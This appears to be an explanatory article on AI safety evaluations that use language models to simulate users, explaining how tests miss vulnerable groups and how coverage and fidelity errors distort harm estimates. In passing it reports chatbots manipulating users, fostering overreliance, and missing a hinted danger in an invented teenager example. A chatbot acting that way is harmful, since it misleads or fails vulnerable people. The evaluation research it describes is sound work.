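# Vulnerable and atypical users missing from AI safety tests with simulated people

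## How simulated-user tests work and what a missing group does to the result

In simulated-user testing, a language model instead of a person writes the human side of a conversation with the AI system being evaluated. Developers and outside researchers use these tests to estimate how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, manipulates people, or draws them into overreliance, which means depending on an AI system more than its reliability or their own interests warrant. Without further instructions, the language model tends to play an articulate, cooperative, emotionally steady adult. The test then omits or poorly imitates people in crisis, minors, people with cognitive impairments and highly suggestible people. A chatbot's mistakes are also most likely to hurt these people, so their absence can distort the result far out of proportion to their numbers.

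Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some focus on showing that tests with default users make AI look safer than it is. Others write detailed character descriptions to simulate vulnerable users, and a third group trusts only evidence from real people and from clinicians who play the role of users.

### The test loop

A test has three parties. The simulated user is a language model told to write the human side of the conversation. The target model is the AI system whose behaviour the tester wants to measure. The judge, usually another language model but sometimes a person, scores the finished conversation against a rubric, a written list of what counts as good and bad behaviour.

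The tester first writes a persona that describes the simulated user's age, circumstances, state of mind and aims. This persona goes into the simulated user's instructions but is not shown to the target model. The simulated user writes an opening message, and a program relays messages between the two until the simulated user stops or the conversation reaches a set limit. The judge then reads the transcript and answers the rubric's questions, and the tester adds up the scores across all personas. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, recommends 100 personas, with two conversations each and at most 30 turns per conversation. Its judge model answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, and each answer determines the next question. Models from one family may fill all three roles, as OpenAI's GPT models did in some of the runs in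 *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley and colleagues, 2026).

Earlier tests often gave the target model a fixed dialogue and scored only its last reply. With a simulated user, the conversation can go differently each time, depending on what the target model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, gives this as the reason for moving to simulated users in tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In the self-harm simulations, 91.3% of the model's messages complied with OpenAI's policies. This score is per message, so it doesn't show how many conversations contained a violation. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of a violation, about 18% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one.

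A default simulated user is one that receives a task but no description of vulnerability or unusual behaviour. Much can depend on the persona. In both versions of an invented example, the user's stepfather becomes violent when he drinks, he is out drinking now, and the user is afraid to be there when he comes home.

The default simulated user opens with "My stepfather becomes violent when he drinks, and he will be back in about an hour. I'm worried about my safety. What are my options?" The target model asks whether the user is in immediate danger, gives an emergency number and a domestic-violence helpline, and suggests going to a neighbour or relative before the stepfather returns. The simulated user thanks it, asks what to pack, and ends the conversation. The judge passes the model on every item.

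A frightened fifteen-year-old might start with "how late do buses run on sundays". The target model replies that timetables vary and recommends a transit app. The teenager asks "can u stay in the station all night or do they make u leave", and the model answers that most stations close after the last service. The next message reads "ok. its just loud here when hes been out". The model replies with sympathy about noisy households and suggests earplugs. The teenager types "lol ok thx" and the conversation ends. The judge marks it as a failure because the model never acknowledged the danger, asked about safety or mentioned anyone who could help.

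The target model had the same settings in both runs, but the users differed in age and in disclosure style, which is how openly a user states a risk, from a plain statement to a vague hint. Developers are familiar with the problem of hints like the teenager's. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes warning signs that are scattered across one long conversation, or several separate ones, and look ordinary one at a time. A tester who runs only the default version learns that the target model can give good advice about violence at home, but not whether it detects the danger when nobody names it.

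### Why testers simulate users

To find out with real people whether an untested chatbot makes a crisis worse, a tester would have to let people in crisis use it, which would expose them to the harm under investigation. Paying healthy people to pretend to be in crisis avoids that danger, but Belli and colleagues decided against this too, because it raises its own ethical questions, is expensive and does not scale.

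Simulation is cheaper than using people. Belli and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one provider's model at around $220 in May 2026, with two different models playing the users and two more acting as judges. For an assessment announced in August 2026, the evaluation group Transluce ran over 50,000 conversations, with more than a million messages, between simulated users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. Human effort is far scarcer. Bentley and colleagues had six clinicians rate 90 conversations to check an automated judge, with three clinicians reading each conversation.

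Speed and repeatability matter because developers release new models often and want to compare each with the last. Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri is a toolbox in which an "auditor" model simulates scenarios and a judge model scores the transcripts. The tester can reuse the same personas and rubric, but the simulated user writes new text in every run, so no two runs contain exactly the same conversations.

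Data from live use cannot replace such tests because it arrives only after release. Users' own ratings are also an unreliable warning. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied "disempowerment potential", the potential of a conversation to lead users to hold distorted beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. In feedback from users of Anthropic's Claude, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received approving ratings more often than the average conversation did, so a developer who waited for complaints could miss much of the problem.

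### The four groups

People in crisis are in an acute state such as suicidal intent, psychosis, mania or immediate danger from someone else. The state may pass within days. Minors are users under 18. Cognitively impaired people have lasting or temporary difficulty following, remembering or weighing what they read, for example because of dementia, an intellectual disability, a brain injury or delirium. Highly suggestible people are unusually likely to accept and act on what another party asserts or implies. They are the hardest of the four groups to count because they share no diagnosis or age limit.

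A user is vulnerable to a particular AI behaviour if their state or circumstances make that behaviour more likely to harm them, or make the harm worse. A chatbot that enthusiastically confirms a story about secret surveillance does little damage to a novelist writing a thriller, but it may do a great deal to someone in the early stages of psychosis. That person might cope with a wrong answer about train fares as well as the novelist would, so belonging to a group does not make someone vulnerable to everything. The EU AI Act takes a related approach in banning certain AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

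OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports stricter thresholds for users under 18 than for adults on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and access to age-restricted goods, among other things. The same answer can therefore count as safe for an adult and as a failure for a fifteen-year-old, so a judge needs to know the user's age to score it correctly.

A user can be vulnerable without being atypical. An atypical user is someone whose language, understanding or behaviour is far from what the simulator usually produces. Someone who writes in heavy dialect with many misspellings may be atypical but not at all vulnerable, while an executive in a manic episode may write fluent, well-punctuated paragraphs about a plan to sell the family home. These two users are likely to be hard to simulate for different reasons. The simulator must produce unfamiliar language for the dialect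 speaker, but familiar language that reflects disturbed judgment for the executive.

The groups also overlap, since a teenager can be suicidal and highly suggestible at once. A calculation that adds up harm across groups will count some people twice unless it divides users into categories that do not overlap, such as minors in crisis, adults in crisis and minors not in crisis.

### Coverage error and fidelity error

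Suppose that a chatbot's users fall into groups that do not overlap. Write w_g for the share of users who belong to group g, and h_g for the group's harm rate, the proportion of its members whom the chatbot harms over some period. The true harm rate over all users is then

H = Σ w_g h_g

where the sign Σ means adding up over all groups. A test has shares and rates of its own. Let v_g be the share of the test's users who belong to group g, and k_g the harm rate that the test measures for them. The test's estimate is

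T = Σ v_g k_g

Adding and subtracting Σ v_g h_g splits the test's error into two parts:

T − H = Σ (v_g − w_g) h_g + Σ v_g (k_g − h_g)

The sum with the factor (v_g − w_g) is the coverage error, which arises when the test includes groups in the wrong proportions or leaves them out. It is zero when the test's shares match the real ones. The sum with the factor (k_g − h_g) is the fidelity error, which arises when the AI behaves differently with simulated members of a group than with real ones. It is zero when each simulated group triggers harm as often as the real group does.

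This reading of k_g − h_g assumes that the judge scores correctly. A judge that misses harmful replies would lower k_g even if the simulated users were perfect. The assumption looks tolerable for suicide risk. Bentley and colleagues found that an automated judge's ratings agreed with the consensus of clinicians at 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77. The same clinicians gave the realism of the simulated users mixed ratings, which suggests that the simulated users are a weaker part of the test than the judge in this setting. The reading also assumes that a bad reply in a transcript stands for a real injury. Simulated users cannot be injured, so testers always count risky behaviour as a proxy.

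In a hypothetical example, 1% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and the chatbot harms 20% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. The vulnerable users contribute 0.01 × 20% = 0.2 percentage points to the true harm rate and the others contribute 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.099 points, for a total of 0.299%. Vulnerable users therefore make up about two thirds of the people harmed.

A test without any vulnerable users gives 0.1%, about a third of the true figure, no matter how many conversations the tester runs. The whole shortfall is coverage error. The tester could then add vulnerable personas in exactly the right proportion. But if these personas state their troubles so clearly and accept help so readily that the target model harms only 2% of them, the estimate rises only to 0.01 × 2% + 0.099% = 0.119%. A fidelity error of −0.18 percentage points has replaced the coverage error, and the result is almost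 as wrong as before. The tester may well trust it more, because the list of personas now includes the vulnerable group.

Coverage and fidelity errors can also cancel. If vulnerable personas made up 10% of the test and the simulated harm rate were again 2%, the estimate would be 0.29%, very close to the true rate, but only because a coverage error of about +1.79 points would offset a fidelity error of −1.8 points. The estimate would no longer match if a new model changed either group's harm rate. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that a test represents its groups correctly.

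Developers often use tests to choose between models, and leaving out a group can reverse the ranking because the resulting error can differ between models. For example, with the vulnerable share still at 1%, model A might harm 0.05% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones, while model B harms 0.1% of ordinary users and 5% of vulnerable ones. On default simulated users, A appears to harm half as many users as B. Over all users, A harms about 0.35% and B about 0.15%, so A harms more than twice as many. With these harm rates, B is safer whenever the vulnerable share exceeds about 0.2%.

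Adding vulnerable personas does not correct the models' ranking if the personas elicit too little harm. Suppose simulation cuts both models' harm rates for vulnerable users to a tenth of their true values, which gives 3% for A and 0.5% for B. The comparison within the vulnerable group is still correct, but the overall estimates are about 0.08% for A and 0.10% for B, so A again looks safer even though it is worse. If testers publish each group's rate separately, readers can still see that A is worse for vulnerable users.

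This depends on harm rates differing between groups, and there is evidence from real use that they do. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. After a screening step, a language model graded each relevant conversation for disempowerment potential and for the user's vulnerability, both from none to severe. The rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose with each step up the vulnerability scale. Among conversations with that potential, signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or taken an action they regretted also became more common as vulnerability increased.

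The finding is a correlation, and subject matter may explain part of it. People in distress talk more about relationships and health, where Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential in about 8% and 5% of conversations respectively, compared with less than 1% in software development. One language model also graded both the user's state and the AI's conduct from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could raise both grades. It is therefore uncertain how much of the difference vulnerability itself causes. The arithmetic above only requires that harm be concentrated among certain users, which the topic figures also support. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, so a test whose tasks followed average use would spend much of its effort there.

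### How large the groups are

The best-known counts come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated the share of weekly users and the share of messages that showed three kinds of warning sign. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion. The last column of the table applies the 2025 shares to one billion users, assuming the shares have not changed.

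| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week at one billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

The shares may well have changed, but OpenAI's posts of February and May 2026 on its mental health work give no newer figures. The closest later figure is for another developer's product. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations, or 0.33%. Their category is wider, covering acute crisis and severely compromised judgment of any kind, and they counted conversations, whereas OpenAI counted users and messages. The unit affects the weights in the formula, so a tester who measures harm per conversation needs the group's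 share of conversations. For suicidal planning or intent, OpenAI's share of users is three times its share of messages, although the message count includes vaguer signs.

The three rows of the table also can't be summed, because one person can show several signs. Depending on the overlap, between 0.15% and 0.37% of users show at least one sign. The order of models A and B reversed when about 0.2% of users were vulnerable, so real crisis groups are roughly the size at which such reversals begin.

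The shares are uncertain because these groups are rare. OpenAI compares the task to medical screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 150 of 100,000 users are suicidal, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 135 suicidal users and almost 1,000 others. Only about 12% of the flags would be correct, and a developer who counted flags would estimate the group at more than seven times its real size. A detector can just as easily undercount the group. One that looks for explicit statements would miss the teenager who asked about buses.

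None of these figures covers cognitively impaired or highly suggestible users separately. Minors, by contrast, are not rare. A Virginia commission's *Supplementary Report* (2026) on AI chatbots cites a Pew survey from the same year in which around 64% of American teenagers and 50% of adults used chatbots. A test that leaves out minors omits a substantial part of the public, and their harm rate would not have to be extreme to change the total.

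### Oversampling and reweighting

Drawing test users at random from a realistic population is an inefficient way to include rare groups. If a group makes up 0.15% of users, each draw misses it with probability 0.9985, and n draws all miss it with probability 0.9985 to the power n. That probability falls below 5% only when n reaches about 2,000. A tester who drew 100 personas would have an 86% chance of including no one from the group. A single member would provide almost no information about the group's harm rate. To include 100 members, enough to estimate a true rate of 20% to within about eight percentage points, the tester would need about 67,000 draws.

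Survey statisticians usually solve this problem by oversampling the rare group, which means including far more of its members than its real share would justify. They then reweight the results by multiplying each group's measured rate by its real share and adding the products. In the running example, a tester could run 5,000 conversations with vulnerable users and 5,000 with ordinary ones. If the simulation is faithful, about 1,000 of the conversations with vulnerable users and 5 of those with ordinary users end in harm. The raw average of 10.05% is far too high, but reweighting gives the true figure, 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.299%. The tester also learns the vulnerable group's own rate to within about one percentage point.

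Reweighting needs good estimates of the groups' real shares, because errors in those estimates affect the result. If the vulnerable share in the example were 0.5% or 2% instead of 1%, true harm would be about 0.2% or 0.5%, respectively. This uncertainty is manageable, since the tester can publish the harm rate for each group and others can recalculate the result when better estimates of the shares are available.

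Safety testers commonly oversample vulnerable groups, often without reweighting the results. The clinicians behind the personas of Belli and colleagues made 30% of them high risk for suicide, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% no risk. That mix makes sense for examining how a chatbot handles risk, but it does not resemble the general public. OpenAI's tests go further by selecting difficult cases within the at-risk group. In October 2025, an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI cautioned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It gives a similar warning about the tests for users under 18 in the GPT-6 Astra card. According to the GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI uses measurements of live traffic to track how common a risk is, and tests before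 release to examine conversations closer to a worst case.

Weighting these worst-case scores by group share cannot turn them into a harm rate. Weighting assumes that the group members in the test are a representative sample of their group, but the developer chose these conversations because earlier models handled them badly. Knowing that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning does not tell us how many of them talk like the users in the hard cases.

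Reweighting does not correct fidelity error. In the earlier example, the target model harms simulated vulnerable users at a rate of 2%, when the true rate is 20%. With 5,000 conversations per group, the raw average is 1.05% and the reweighted estimate is 0.119%, the same as in the test with correct shares, because the correct weights are applied to a wrong rate. Running more conversations only makes the estimate of that wrong rate more precise. With 5,000, the range is about 1.6% to 2.4%, which can look reassuring because it is narrow but is far below 20%.

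| Test design | Estimate | Coverage error (points) | Fidelity error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vulnerable users | 0.100% | −0.199 | 0 |
| Correct shares, simulated rate 2% | 0.119% | 0 | −0.180 |
| Half vulnerable, faithful, no reweighting | 10.050% | +9.751 | 0 |
| Half vulnerable, faithful, reweighted | 0.299% | 0 | 0 |
| Half vulnerable, simulated rate 2%, reweighted | 0.119% | 0 | −0.180 |

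Some fidelity errors turn out to be coverage errors. Suppose that simulated teenagers in danger at home nearly always say so, while many real ones only hint. If the tester treats teenagers as a single group, this is a fidelity error. If the tester separates those who speak plainly from those who hint, the error is in the proportions, and oversampling the hinting teenagers and then reweighting can repair it, as long as someone knows how common hinting is. The repair fails when the simulated hints are easier to read than real ones. Neither finer groups nor anything else inside the loop can fix that, because the real harm rate h_g appears nowhere in it. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) point to the same gap in *Beyond Simulations*, where they write that the test sets commonly used for mental health have an unknown relationship to the language of real users. To estimate the fidelity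 error, researchers have to compare simulated conversations with those of real members of the group.

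## The view that default simulated users make AI look safer than it is

In the example of the violent stepfather, the default simulated user named the danger, asked for options and accepted the advice, so the target model had few chances to make a mistake. Many researchers who study simulated users think most tests go this way. The language model plays a user with clarity, patience and good judgement, which the people most at risk often lack. Testers then never see how the target model responds to users without these qualities, so they underestimate harm, especially to the people who are easiest to hurt.

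On this view, tests with default simulated users would show too little harm even for ordinary adults, because real people of every kind are vaguer and less patient than the model that plays them. Assigning the model a vulnerable persona may not help much, because the same model still writes the messages. Reading the transcripts may not expose the problem either. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which judges compared a GPT model's replies with a real person's and took the model for the human 70% of the time. The paper's explanation is that a model can write the most typical human reply every time, while a real person's replies vary and some look odd.

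### Why language models play an average person

To build a chatbot, developers first train what is called a base model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of mostly human-written text. They then train it further to follow instructions and give complete, orderly, agreeable answers. Testers usually ask this finished assistant to play the user.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested how well assistants stay in role when they play a user. In one experiment, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the target model said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in role in only 39% of cases and otherwise tried to answer its own question. In another, the target model offered to talk about something else, and GPT-4o kept to its original question 71% of the time. The smaller GPT-4o mini did better on both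 tests, which is partly why the paper concludes that better assistants are worse at simulating users.

Assistants also reveal too much too early. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with the assistants that developers had made from them. In a travel-planning exercise, the partner opened by asking how the user was doing. The human participant and a base model both just returned the greeting, but an assistant playing the same user went straight on to ask for outdoor seating and Covid precautions. On average, assistants expressed three to seven times as many of their assigned preferences per message as people did. Part of that difference arises because assistants tend to copy phrases from their instructions, which the model that counted preferences detects easily. Still, a simulated teenager with this habit would mention the stepfather in the first message just because the persona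 mentions him.

Base models and assistants also struggle to play someone who knows less than they do, according to Kang and colleagues. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated participants answered questions more accurately than people did. A simulated user who recognises bad medical advice may question it when a real user would act on it.

Safety training is a second proposed cause. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that it weakens a model's ability to play convincing villains. Despair and confusion are quite different from deceit and cruelty, so this is only indirect evidence about users in distress. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence. It compared language models with 200 real users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and found that real customers often expressed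 strong anger or disappointment to customer service, while simulated ones stayed neutral or positive. Chen and colleagues blame safety and alignment training, but they did not compare models before and after it, so their data don't show that it caused the difference. They had also removed hateful and violent material from the real users' records, so the true difference in tone could be larger.

Further training also reduces variety. A tester who runs one persona a hundred times wants a hundred different users, but Kang and colleagues found that assistants wrote much more similar continuations of the same conversation than base models did. Chen and colleagues measured a related difference in behaviour such as liking and sharing videos. Real users differed from one another about 3.4 times as much as each user's own behaviour varied over time, compared with only about 1.1 to 1.4 times for simulated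 users. When simulated users cluster around the average, unusual people are the first to go missing, and many vulnerable users are unusual in the ways that matter to a safety test.

Telling a model to play a member of a group does not necessarily make it answer as members of that group do. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, asked four language models and 3,200 people in the United States the same open-ended questions. Some of the people answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. When the models played people with impaired vision and described their life in American society, their answers were closer to the imitations than to the answers of people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked about immigration in that role, GPT-4 mentioned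 being unable to see the crowds at the border. The models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every group and measure.

Wang and colleagues trace the imitation to the training text, where writers rarely state their identity. When a text does name a group, an outsider may well have written it. The same probably applies to text about people with dementia or psychosis, which relatives, doctors and journalists often write. Wang and colleagues trace the lack of variety to pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting likely text.

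Kang and colleagues disagree with the second explanation, and the mathematics supports them. Suppose that 70% of a group would answer A and 30% would answer B. A model minimises its pretraining loss by giving A a probability of 70%. If it gave A 100%, a single B answer in the data would make its loss infinite. Ideal pretraining therefore preserves the split. All four models that Wang and colleagues tested had been trained further as chat assistants, so the flat answers could have come from that stage. But one of the four was trained on data without moralising replies, which suggests that safety training alone does not explain the flatness.

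The dispute affects which remedy could work. If later training removes the variety, testers can recover much of it by using base models as users. But a base model can't supply an insider's account that its training text never contained. Kang and colleagues leave open which groups of people pretraining represents badly.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of simulated users with people. It uses tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent must change a booking or process a return while following company policy. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three people per task, then ran the same tasks with 31 different simulated users. The agent being tested was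 GPT-5.2 throughout.

The researchers compared behaviour on four dimensions. Communication style includes length and politeness. Information pattern describes how much users reveal and how early. Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty, and error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach. The differences can be large, as they were when GPT-4o played the customer.

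| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite expressions | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

For each feature, Zhou and colleagues calculated a similarity score from the simulated users' value M and the human value H:

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

A feature scores 100 when simulated and real customers have equal values for it. GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness and about 7 for its rate of short messages. Each dimension's score is the average of its features' scores. The User-Sim Index averages six numbers, each out of 100: the four dimension scores, how closely the target model's success rates with simulated and real customers match, and how closely the two groups' ratings of the service in a survey afterwards match. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1,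 reached 76.0. Separate groups of people, compared with one another in the same way, reached 92.7.

Averaging the six scores can hide large differences between them. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 87.6 for error reaction, close to the human 93.5, but only 45.1 for communication style, where people scored 87.4. The error-reaction score is also less informative than it sounds, because Zhou and colleagues counted angry or accusing words and changes of approach in all messages, not just those that followed a mistake by the target model.

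In one airline task, the target model kept bringing up the wrong reservation. The human customer bluntly refused and twice wrote that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right reservation and told the target model to add three bags to the wrong one. In a retail task, a person returning an air purifier answered in fragments and needed eight messages, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three.

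The target model completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, completing up to 77.8%. The failure rate fell from 36.4% with people to 22.2% with the simulated customer that produced the best result, so a test using that customer missed about two fifths of the failures that occurred with people. Zhou and colleagues call these conditions an "easy mode".

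Not every simulated user makes the target model look better than it is. Naous and colleagues trained a model called UserLM-8b on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On coding and mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 74.6% with a GPT-4o user but 57.4% with UserLM-8b, and Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. But on tau-bench, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, well below GPT-4o's 71.2, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the target model's low success with such specialised simulators to the simulators' poor grasp of complicated instructions. *MIMESIS* (2026), a paper on training simulated users, warns more generally that a harder conversation isn't necessarily more realistic. The 17-point drop therefore can't be used to measure how much better default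 users make a model look. The comparison with 451 people is much better evidence, though it covers only one kind of task.

Zhou and colleagues tried telling the simulated user to be more difficult. On 50 tasks, they instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, still far above the human 11%. It expressed uncertainty at twice the human rate, up from before, and used emotional language less often. Its score on the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. They regard this as a small first experiment that does not rule out better results with better instructions.

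Newer work also finds gaps between simulated and real users. In *AutoSim* (2026), a default simulated user of a search system wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Several rewritten prompts changed the averages, but a classifier could still separate real from simulated sessions with a score of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Changing the model's weights closed the gap. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that a successor to UserLM-8b raised the best result on the paper's own measure from 14.1% to 46.2%, but real conversations still scored more than 30 points higher. Simulated users are improving mainly through new training, so a tester who prompts an ordinary assistant gets little of the benefit.

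Default simulated users can also mislead developers who train a model on simulated conversations, because better results with these users may bring no improvement for real ones. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. One copy trained with an assistant model playing the user. As training went on, separate model judges gave its conversations with that simulator higher scores, yet people preferred it to the untrained original only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator built from real users' messages won 58.1% of its comparisons. On a separate benchmark, adding persona descriptions to the role-playing simulator improved the assistants trained with it but did not close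 the gap.

### Which users the simulator resembles

Zhou and colleagues treated their participants as one population. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated users represent some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and grouped them by age and by dialect or country, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person was given four retail tasks from tau-bench, with GPT-4o as the target model.

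To choose the tasks, they first ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o on both sides. A task could succeed in anything from none to all of the five runs, which gives six levels of difficulty, and they picked three tasks from each level. They then measured how far the simulated success rates were from the real ones:

E = Σ p_i |r_i − s_i|

Here p_i is the share of the participants' attempts at difficulty level i, r_i is the success rate with real users at that level, s_i is the success rate with simulated users, and E is the calibration error. The vertical bars remove the sign, so E measures the size of the errors but not their direction.

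American participants identified themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The target model succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second.

| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, African American Vernacular English | Gap (points) | Calibration errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
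| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 | 13.0 and 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 | 11.3 and 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 | 14.5 and 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 | 11.7 and 20.3 |

The success gap more than doubles from the youngest group to the oldest. The difference remained statistically significant when Seshadri and colleagues controlled for education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 members, so its exact figure is uncertain. The difference in calibration error is largest in the middle age group. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

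Since the six levels have simulated success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the simulated average is 50% by construction. This is almost exactly the real average for speakers of Standard American English, but it is about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English and nearly 17 points too high for the oldest of these speakers. Even the match for Standard American English speakers is partly luck, because errors of 11.7 points at the separate levels happen to cancel in the average.

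Those errors run in both directions. On the hardest tasks, where the target model had failed every time with simulated users, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with American users. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded in only 39.0%. The result on the hardest tasks counts against the claim that default users always make a model look better, but part of it comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. When the simulated rate is 0%, the real rate can only be the same or higher. A task with a true success rate of 20% would also fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so even a perfect simulator would produce some of this gap. At the 100% level, simulation can only match or overstate real success. At the 60% level, errors are possible in either direction, and the simulated rate was 21 points too high.

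The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, but only 40% of those with simulated users. People misunderstood things, were ambiguous or did only part of the task. This may be the more important finding for safety testers, because correct advice can still hurt someone who misreads it, and a simulated user who follows instructions precisely will seldom reveal such a failure.

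### When the judge assumes an average user

Splitting a test's error into coverage and fidelity assumes that the judge scores correctly. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues questioned that assumption in *Safe for Whom?* (2025). A judge who knows nothing about the user has to imagine one, and tends to imagine somebody fairly secure. For example, advice to put every spare dollar towards a credit-card debt suits a person with a steady income and savings, but could leave someone with a chronic illness and no savings unable to pay for medicine next month.

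Kempermann and colleagues had a language model write everyday questions about health and money based on Reddit posts. They put some of these questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each conversation was one question and one answer, with no simulated user. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, judged each answer twice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a user with one of these profiles.

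When the judge was told about users' circumstances, the typical score for highly vulnerable people fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For people of medium vulnerability, it fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. For those of low vulnerability, the score given without this information was about right or slightly too strict. The judge scored the same answers both times, so the entire difference came from the information about the user.

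Real users often say something about themselves, and a good chatbot can adapt. Kempermann and colleagues tested how much this helps by adding one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. They chose the facts either by what professionals considered relevant or by what regular chatbot users said they would mention, and the two lists largely agreed. With the added facts, scores for highly vulnerable people rose from 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below what the judge gave when it did not see the profile. People who are ashamed or confused might disclose less than the surveyed users said they would.

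The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate o3's scores against human experts on a large scale, whereas Bentley and colleagues had checked their suicide-risk judge against clinicians. A language model that reads a long list of hardships might mark down almost any answer that fails to mention them. The pattern was the same for three target models and two subjects, but o3 scored them all, so any bias in its judgments would affect every result. The study also used only three profiles per theme at each level of vulnerability. The direction of the effect is believable, since the same advice can carry different risks for different people, but the two-point drop is not a reliable measure of how much harm ordinary tests miss.

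### From failed tasks to harm

Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. counted completed bookings and returns. Concluding from these counts that default simulated users hide harm requires assuming that whatever helps a model complete a task also helps it avoid hurting people. This is plausible when harm results from a misunderstanding. If a customer gives the order number at once, or a frightened teenager states the danger at once, the target model doesn't have to find it out.

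The view is less plausible when harm results from a user going along with the target model. In trials by Naous and colleagues, GPT-4o as a simulated user gave up its own question 29% of the time when the target model suggested something else, compared with about 5% for UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues give no figure for people, but a user that pliable might make a chatbot look more manipulative than it is. The simulated user's extra knowledge would have the opposite effect, by making false claims easier to resist. The customer-service results can't show which effect would be larger.

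Even task success is a doubtful measure of how people fare. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the benchmark scored some conversations as failures, but human customers considered 70.6% of these successful. The benchmark checks whether a database ends in the expected state, and a customer can be satisfied even when it doesn't. *MIMESIS* states as a limitation of its own results that neither task success nor a simulator's realism measures effects on users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare.

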